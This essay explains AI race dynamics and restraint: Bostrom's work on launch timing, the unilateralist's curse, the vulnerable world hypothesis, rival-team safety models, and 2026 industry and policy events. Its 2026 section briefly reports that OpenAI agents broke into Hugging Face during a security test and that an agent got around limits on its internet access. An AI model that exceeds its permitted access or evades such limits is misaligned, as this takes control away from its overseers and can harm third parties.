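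A laboratory that leaves the race also gives up its chance of winning. If being first is worth $10 billion and the laboratory has a one in ten chance, leaving costs its owners $1 billion on average. The world doesn't lose this money, because another laboratory wins it. Leaving does improve safety, but it is a bad bargain for the owners, who pay the full $1 billion and share the benefit with eight billion other people.

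In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the harm of delay in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most causes of death. He compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about risky surgery, where waiting is also dangerous. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

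People can also delay a launch to allow more safety research. By Bostrom's figures, about 1.1% of people die during a delay of 5.3 months. If launching today carries a 20% risk, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 19.1% or less. For most of the starting risks and rates of safety progress that he considers, the best delay is at most a few years.

These results depend heavily on the promise of extremely long lives, and Bostrom counts only people already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a far longer delay for a small cut in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003.

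### The unilateralist's curse

So far the danger has come from people looking after themselves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can do harm even if every member wants only the common good. If each of 100 independent actors has a 1% chance of going ahead with a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is

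1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

In their model, each actor estimates the value of a project with some random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone goes ahead therefore depends only on the highest estimate, even if the group's average is very accurate. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one actor alone will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 50% with four actors and 58% with five.

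In the 1850s many people could have released European rabbits in Australia, where there were almost no wild ones. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two to hunt, saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something good. A treaty that needs every country's consent will fail if one country underestimates its value and withholds consent, even if that country means well.

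The 63% figure depends on the 100 actors making their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same evidence, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that someone goes ahead is closer to 1%.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to get there:

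- The actors can share their evidence before deciding, unless the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.
- Each can assume that their own estimate is the highest and lower it accordingly, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. In one example, two actors should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1.
- They can keep their own opinions but let a law, an institution or a majority vote decide.

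In the example with five actors, the project wrongly goes ahead 58% of the time if everyone acts alone, but only 3% of the time if they follow a majority vote. If one of the five ignores the vote, the chance rises to 17%.

The remedy's main weakness is that it needs nearly everyone to comply, and those who refuse are likely to be the most eager to proceed. If 90 of the 100 actors hold back and the other ten each have the usual 1% chance of proceeding, the risk that someone proceeds falls from 63% to about 10%. If those ten each have a 5% chance, it falls only to 40%. National laws don't solve the problem, because the project can go ahead in whichever country is most favorable to it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA pause as a success, but it only had to hold within one close-knit profession.

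The principle might also have stopped some useful rebels. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rebels who were right and forget those who were wrong, and that the vote could include outsiders. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in the past, when scholars deferred too much to authority.

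### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds rivalry by modelling n teams that race to build a powerful AI. The same reasoning applies to any technology with a large prize for being first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

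A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. It stops cutting where the gain equals the loss:

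se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by accepting a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of a safe outcome's value that the runner-up loses if the leader wins. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%.

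Teams might also know only their own capability, in which case the weaker ones take bigger risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

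In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because they can't react to how close it is. In the last row, where skill makes little difference and the teams are less hostile, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, probably because a team that sees it has a clear lead can be more careful.

The teams in this model can't make agreements, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to arms control, where treaty inspection works by showing rivals what each other has. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. So secrecy may help when rivals have no hope of a deal, but it makes restraint harder when a deal is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk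 of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to produce secrecy in any case.

People seem to respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Their unsafe choices varied with the state of the race, not with the size of the risk or their general attitude to risk. However, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. People might be more careful, or less, when a disaster would hit everyone.

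If a technology is dangerous enough, restraint could be in a country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version with two countries, the winner gains W, the loser loses W, and a catastrophe costs each of them C. A country that races alone can expect 0.85W − 0.15C, which is negative if C is more than about 5.7 times W. In that case, neither country wants to start racing. But if one is already racing, the other can't remove the 15% risk by pausing, and it would certainly lose the race. It does better to join in, unless a second racer makes a catastrophe much more likely.

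### How holding back alone can backfire

Restraint by one country or company can leave the world in more danger than before. People usually mention three ways this could happen.

Restricted work may move somewhere with weaker rules. Private donors and American states, for example, paid for embryo research that the federal government wouldn't fund. But usually only some of the work moves. The best estimates of how much come from climate policy. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion combined 25 economic studies and found that when a group of countries cuts carbon emissions, other countries' emissions rise by about 14% of the cut on average. At that rate, the extra emissions abroad would cancel the benefit only if each tonne did about seven times as much harm as a tonne at home. Most of those studies were simulations, though, and the share could be higher for research, because a few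 scientists can move more easily than a steelworks.

Careful developers may also lose their influence by leaving. On Verfassungsblog, Maas describes the fear that restraint would give the field over to less scrupulous developers. Suppose one of ten equally good laboratories would run a 5% risk of disaster if it came first, and the other nine would each run a 20% risk. The average risk is 18.5%, and it rises to 20% if the careful laboratory leaves. Leaving is still worthwhile if the extra 5.3 months help the others reduce their risk by more than 1.5 percentage points.

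There is little evidence on how much influence people keep by staying on a project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is not encouraging. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany never came close. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Most of his colleagues stayed, even after Germany surrendered. Leo Szilard argued for demonstrating the bomb over an empty area, and many of the scientists later wanted international control of atomic energy. Bostrom says their views had little influence because they no longer controlled nuclear policy. But this was a wartime military project, and scientists whom a company can't easily replace may have more power.

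A careful developer that stays in the race may not remain careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition moves people from safety research to making systems more capable. Some safety methods also work only while a system's abilities stay within a certain range, so a developer that races past that range can no longer use them.

Unused inputs can accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose developers stop training larger AI systems for three years, but the computing power they can afford keeps doubling every year. When they resume, they can use eight times as much at once, instead of taking three smaller steps and learning from each.

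Nobody has observed such a jump in progress after a deliberate pause in AI. The closest case may be neural networks, the basis of most modern AI. Maas notes that other approaches attracted attention and funding early on, which may have delayed neural networks by decades. Video games had created a market for fast graphics chips, and in 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of these chips to train a network for an image recognition contest. It had a 15% error rate, compared with 26% for the next best entry. So progress can jump when people discover a use for equipment that already exists. But AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a long pause would probably slow production. If computing power grew by only 30% a year during the pause, the jump would be 2.2-fold.

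In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom often favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. A short pause leaves little time for inputs to accumulate. But developers would have to stop when they are closest to the reward, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### AI in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the race model behaves in roughly the same way.

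Both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI later paused some work anyway. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic said it had stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused more work in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Both companies were responding to failures in their own systems, so the pauses are weak evidence that either would stop just because a rival might be reckless.

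In July the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to coordinate their speed and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

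President Donald Trump refused to slow development, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down.

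### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Most restraints on technology so far have been violated to some degree, and the world has survived. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies for which a single violation could be catastrophic.

He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that:

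- states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law,
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and
- people's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

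Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain why. If the government had closed physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out.

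Partial measures do little in such a world. Suppose a new weapon would let one person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone on Earth, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Halving the number of people who want to use the weapon is equivalent to only about a third of a step in a range of about four, so it would prevent devastation in roughly 8% of cases. Bostrom's estimate is 5 or 10%. Developing defences faster gives people more time, but it can't solve the problem if attack permanently keeps its advantage.

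Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software monitoring the feeds for signs that the wearer is preparing a mass killing. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The tags wouldn't stop governments from attacking one another, so the world would also need an institution that could overrule them, or one country strong enough to do so. The system would have to be in place before a dangerous discovery, because afterwards there might be only days or hours to act.

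The obvious objection is that the system could enable tyranny. A dictator could use the tags to find every opponent, and if a bad government took over the whole world, there would be no other country to escape to or learn from. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and doesn't say whether the system would be worth having. He suggests designs in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can see the data. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

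His case is stronger the more likely a black ball is. Suppose surveillance and world government would cut the risk of devastation this century from 10% to 1%, but carry a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. They would be worth having if such a tyranny would be less than 1.8 times as bad as devastation. If they instead cut the risk from 2% to 0.2%, tyranny would have to be less than 0.36 times as bad. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that people make bad policy when they reason from very unlikely, extreme cases.

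Feasibility is at least as serious a problem. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. Bostrom himself recommends starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. He also observes that surveillance is improving much faster than global governance. The world could therefore end up with the surveillance he proposes, which dictators want, but without the global governance needed to restrain states.

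Every country would also have to take part. Bostrom compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries might have to force it to join, and if it had nuclear weapons, that could start the kind of war the system was meant to prevent.
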